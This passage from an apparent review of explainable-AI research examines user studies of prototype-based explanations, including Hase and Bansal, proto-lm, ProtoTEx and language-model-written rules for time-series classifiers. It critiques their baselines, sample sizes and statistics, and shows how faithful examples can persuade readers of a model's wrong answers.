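1. Study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
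2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the output for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, students knew the original input's true label and the model's prediction for it. They predicted the model's output for each edited version of the input twice, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Random edits changed the model's prediction about half the time.

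The table shows how prototypes changed the students' accuracy, in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

| Results included | Change | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, both tests | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 0.42 |
| Tabular data, both tests | +1.7 | −8.4 to +11.8 | 0.71 |
| Forward test, both kinds of data | −2.6 | −12.2 to +7.0 | 0.57 |
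| Counterfactual test, both kinds of data | +9.5 | +1.0 to +18.1 | 0.03 |

Only the counterfactual result is statistically significant, and its interval ranges from a negligible benefit to a very large one. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons across the five methods. If no explanation had any effect, about one comparison would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Two did, the counterfactual result and LIME on tabular data, which had a gain of 11.3 points. The counterfactual result is therefore promising but needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

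Students also saw the same items twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so part of any gain could come from practice. The effect of practice was probably small, because accuracy fell or barely changed with several methods.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. This is plausible because the forward test required students to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some found difficult. In practice, users would usually see the explanation next to the prediction, as in the counterfactual test.

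In one successful case, the model labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The prototype was a review calling a film "perfectly acceptable" though not great, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. Both words remain in the edited version, which suggests that the label will stay positive. Among students who saw prototypes or LIME, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

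In a less successful case, the edit changed three words of a positive review, including replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", and the prediction became negative. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after students saw explanations, and no method improved on the students' first attempt. The prototype was praise for another film, with no words marked as important. A similar example can show that the original review had enough in common with positive reviews, but not which words the model needed to predict a positive label.

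### When knowing the right answer is enough

Xie and colleagues report much higher scores for proto-lm. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict the model's output on 50 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 50 question-and-sentence pairs from QNLI, with three workers per example.

| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
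| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| The five most similar prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

(Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients both score words by tracing the model's output back to its input.)

These scores are hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues used their most accurate models, which classified about 97 percent of SST-2 examples and 95 percent of QNLI examples correctly. A worker who ignored the explanations and always gave the true label would have matched the model more often than workers with prototypes did. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions.

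Prototypes can also reveal the model's label. If the five prototypes nearest to a review are all complaints, the model probably labeled it negative, and a worker can infer this without learning anything that would help with the next review. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing people on inputs other than the ones explained.

The random prototypes are a weak baseline. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would match the model about half the time, but workers shown random prototypes matched it only 42.3 percent of the time on SST-2. The irrelevant examples evidently confused them. Xie and colleagues also tested workers without explanations, which is a better baseline, but base their conclusion on the comparison with random prototypes. The lead over LIME is only 2.7 points on SST-2 and 1.7 on QNLI, which amounts to a handful of answers in a test of this size.

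Das and colleagues ran a similar test with ProtoTEx, their propaganda detector, but half of the model's predictions in the test were wrong. Participants saw five training sentences and predicted the model's decision. They were right 50 percent of the time when the sentences represented the most influential prototypes, and 43.3 percent of the time when the sentences were random. Random guessing would score 40 percent, because the five possible answers included "I have no idea".

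Participants predicted correctly in 50 percent of cases with prototypes and 43.3 percent with random sentences. The whole difference arose because prototypes made them more willing to answer. They couldn't make a prediction in 8 percent of cases with prototypes, compared with 23.3 percent with random sentences. When they did make one, they were right 54 percent of the time with prototypes (50 / 92) and 56 percent with random sentences (43.3 / 76.7).

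The design of ProtoTEx may have made the task harder. It has only one prototype for harmless sentences, so at least four of the five most influential prototypes must represent propaganda, even when the model classifies a sentence as harmless. A participant who inferred the label from the examples would then give the wrong answer.

### Putting prototypes into words

Curves are harder to describe than text, and people may notice that two of them differ without being able to say how. In 2026, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues tested whether a language model could help put such differences into words (*LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*). An algorithm chose three typical training series for each class, and GPT-5.1 used plots of them to write short rules for telling the classes apart.

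The classifier explained in the study, MiniRocket, doesn't compare inputs with prototypes. The study is therefore evidence about what people learn from examples, but not about the faithfulness of prototype classifiers.

Twenty people took part, all computer science graduate students or people with similar training. Each predicted the classifier's output for ten series from each of two datasets. They saw only prototypes for one dataset and prototypes with rules for the other. The researchers varied the order and which dataset came with rules. After each prediction, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

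| Dataset | Accuracy, prototypes only | Accuracy, with rules | Confidence, prototypes only | Confidence, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 79.8% | 93.0% | 3.13 | 3.75 |
| ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 2.68 | 4.13 |
| Both | 78.4% | 86.1% | 2.90 | 3.94 |

(The confidence figures for Chinatown follow from the other two rows.)

The rules worked well on Chinatown, where one class begins clearly above zero and the other close to it. On ECG200, a set of heart recordings, the rules describe how quickly the curve recovers from an early valley and what it "often" does near the end. Participants complained that such terms were too vague for borderline cases.

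Participants' confidence rose most on ECG200, more than twice as much as on Chinatown, although the rules improved their accuracy least there, by only about two percentage points. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that this could encourage overconfidence where mistakes have serious consequences, and the warning seems justified.

Overall, 13 participants did better with rules, four did equally well and three did worse. But for each dataset, the researchers used whichever of three sets of rules most helped a language model, so typical rules might help less. Participants with more experience of time-series plots were more accurate, while experience with machine learning made no clear difference.

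The same paper shows why a language model is a poor substitute for human participants. On a third dataset, UMD, GPT-5.1 matched the classifier only 38 percent of the time with prototypes and 92 percent with rules. In an earlier study by Håvardstun and colleagues, people matched it 96 percent of the time with prototypes alone. A developer who tested only the language model would wrongly conclude that UMD's prototypes were nearly useless without rules.

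### Helping people detect propaganda

Das and colleagues also tested whether ProtoTEx helps people detect propaganda. They collected 540 responses from Mechanical Turk workers on 20 news sentences. Ten of the sentences contained propaganda, and the model had detected it in five of them. It had wrongly flagged five of the other ten. Participants read definitions of four kinds of propaganda, such as loaded language and exaggeration, and were told that the model was wrong half the time.

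| What participants saw with the sentence | Accuracy at detecting propaganda |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% |
| Five random training sentences | 44% |
| Prototype examples only, model always wrong | 38% |
| Prediction and prototype examples, model always wrong | 26% |
| Prediction and prototype examples, model right 75% of the time | 67% |
| Prediction and prototype examples, model always right | 84% |

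The different levels of model accuracy were not separate experiments. Das and colleagues selected responses afterwards to produce each mixture of correct and incorrect predictions. The results between the two extremes should therefore be close to weighted averages. If q is the share of predictions that are right, people's expected accuracy is

26 + (84 − 26) × q percent.

The formula gives 59 percent, the accuracy people achieved alone, when q is about 0.57. If the model were right less often than that, people would do worse with its help than without it. ProtoTEx's published F1 scores imply an accuracy of about 79 percent on ordinary test data. At that accuracy, the formula gives 72 percent for people who use the model, which is better than people alone but worse than the model alone. This estimate is rough, because people might rely on the model more if they knew it was usually right.

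The 59 percent figure is also an imperfect baseline for the two extremes because it covers all 20 sentences, and the ones the model classified correctly may be easier for people too. Suppose people alone scored 70 percent on those and 48 percent on the rest. The model's help would then have raised accuracy by 14 points when the model was right and lowered it by 22 points when it was wrong, instead of the apparent 25 and 33.

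The study also had no group that saw the prediction without the examples. Much of the 84 percent accuracy may come from people copying the model's answer, so the study can't show how much the prototypes added. The prototypes do seem to influence people on their own, since accuracy was only 38 percent when participants saw misleading examples without the prediction.

### Why persuasive examples can mislead

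When participants saw both ProtoTEx's prediction and its examples, 84 percent of their answers were correct if the model was right. If it was wrong, 74 percent of their answers were wrong or undecided, even though they knew that the model made many mistakes. This suggests that they were not good at recognising its mistakes, since they did not follow its correct predictions much more often than its incorrect ones.

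A completely faithful explanation can still persuade people of a wrong answer. Suppose a model flags the harmless sentence "The senator fought hard for the bill" as propaganda because its wording resembles battle imagery. To explain the label, the model shows five real propaganda sentences that describe politics as war. The reader wants to know whether the label is correct. The examples accurately show why the model chose it, but they may lead the reader to see the senator's sentence as propaganda too.

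The problem is worse when all the examples favour the predicted class, because the reader sees no evidence against it. A display could also include the most similar examples from the other class, such as ordinary news sentences about politicians fighting for bills. A study could test whether this helps people notice mistakes without making them doubt correct predictions.

Xie and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect. When they showed workers the model's output as well as its prototypes, the workers became slightly less accurate. The researchers attribute this to workers copying the model's mistakes.

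### Ratings and claims without readers

Asking people whether an explanation is good takes much less effort than testing what they learn from it, but their answers may not measure usefulness. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the prediction. For text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, but raised accuracy by only 1.0 point. Prototypes averaged 4.45 on text and 4.20 on tabular data, where they scored lowest of any method.

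Hase and Bansal checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output on the edited input correctly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. They rightly say that this doesn't rule out a relationship, but any relationship is too weak or uncertain for ratings to replace a prediction test.

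Participants in the ProtoryNet survey also rated choosing a matching prototype as easier with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet. This is useful for designing a readable display, but it doesn't show that participants understood how the LSTM uses the prototype.

Some recent papers claim benefits for readers without testing them on readers. Wei and Zhu describe ProtoLens's explanations as more "intuitive and user-friendly" than those of earlier models. Their evidence is a set of examples, including five randomly selected film-review prototypes with three training sentences each. Wei and colleagues say that ProtoSurE's sentence-level prototypes fit how people reason about language, but they support its readability only with case studies, and all seven of their metrics are automatic.

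Their claims could well be true, since people in the ProtoryNet survey found short prototypes easier to match. But an example chosen for a paper can only show that a good explanation is possible, not how often users get one or whether it helps them predict the model's behavior.

### Samples, controls and baselines

The studies differ so much that their percentages can't be ranked:

| Study | Readers | Main comparison | Share of model predictions that were wrong |
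|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoryNet, matching | 111 | ProSeNet | Not relevant to the task |
| ProtoryNet, diagnosis | 111, divided between two models | ProSeNet | All |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 students | The same people before explanations | Half of the original inputs |
| proto-lm | Three workers per example | Random prototypes and word-scoring methods | About 3 to 5% |
| ProtoTEx | Crowd workers, 540 responses | No explanation and random sentences | Half |
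| Rules for time series | 20 technical participants | Prototypes without rules | About 2 to 4% |

The small number of wrong predictions matters less in the time-series study than in the proto-lm study. Participants in the time-series study knew nothing about where the series came from, so they had to learn the classes from the explanations, whereas proto-lm's participants could judge film reviews without help.

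A study can have many responses but few participants or test items. ProtoTEx's 540 responses concern only 20 sentences, an average of 27 each, so one oddly worded sentence could affect many responses. Hase and Bansal account for this by recalculating their results with different random selections of both people and items, which partly explains why their confidence intervals are so wide despite more than 2,000 responses.

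None of these studies compared the chosen prototypes with random examples from the predicted class. Random examples would reveal the model's label just as clearly, but they wouldn't show what the model treated as similar to the input. In Arık and Pfister's study of animal photographs, raters scored such random examples almost as highly as the examples the model had chosen. If random examples also helped people predict a text classifier's output just as well, most of the benefit would come from revealing the label, and choosing prototypes carefully would add little for the reader.
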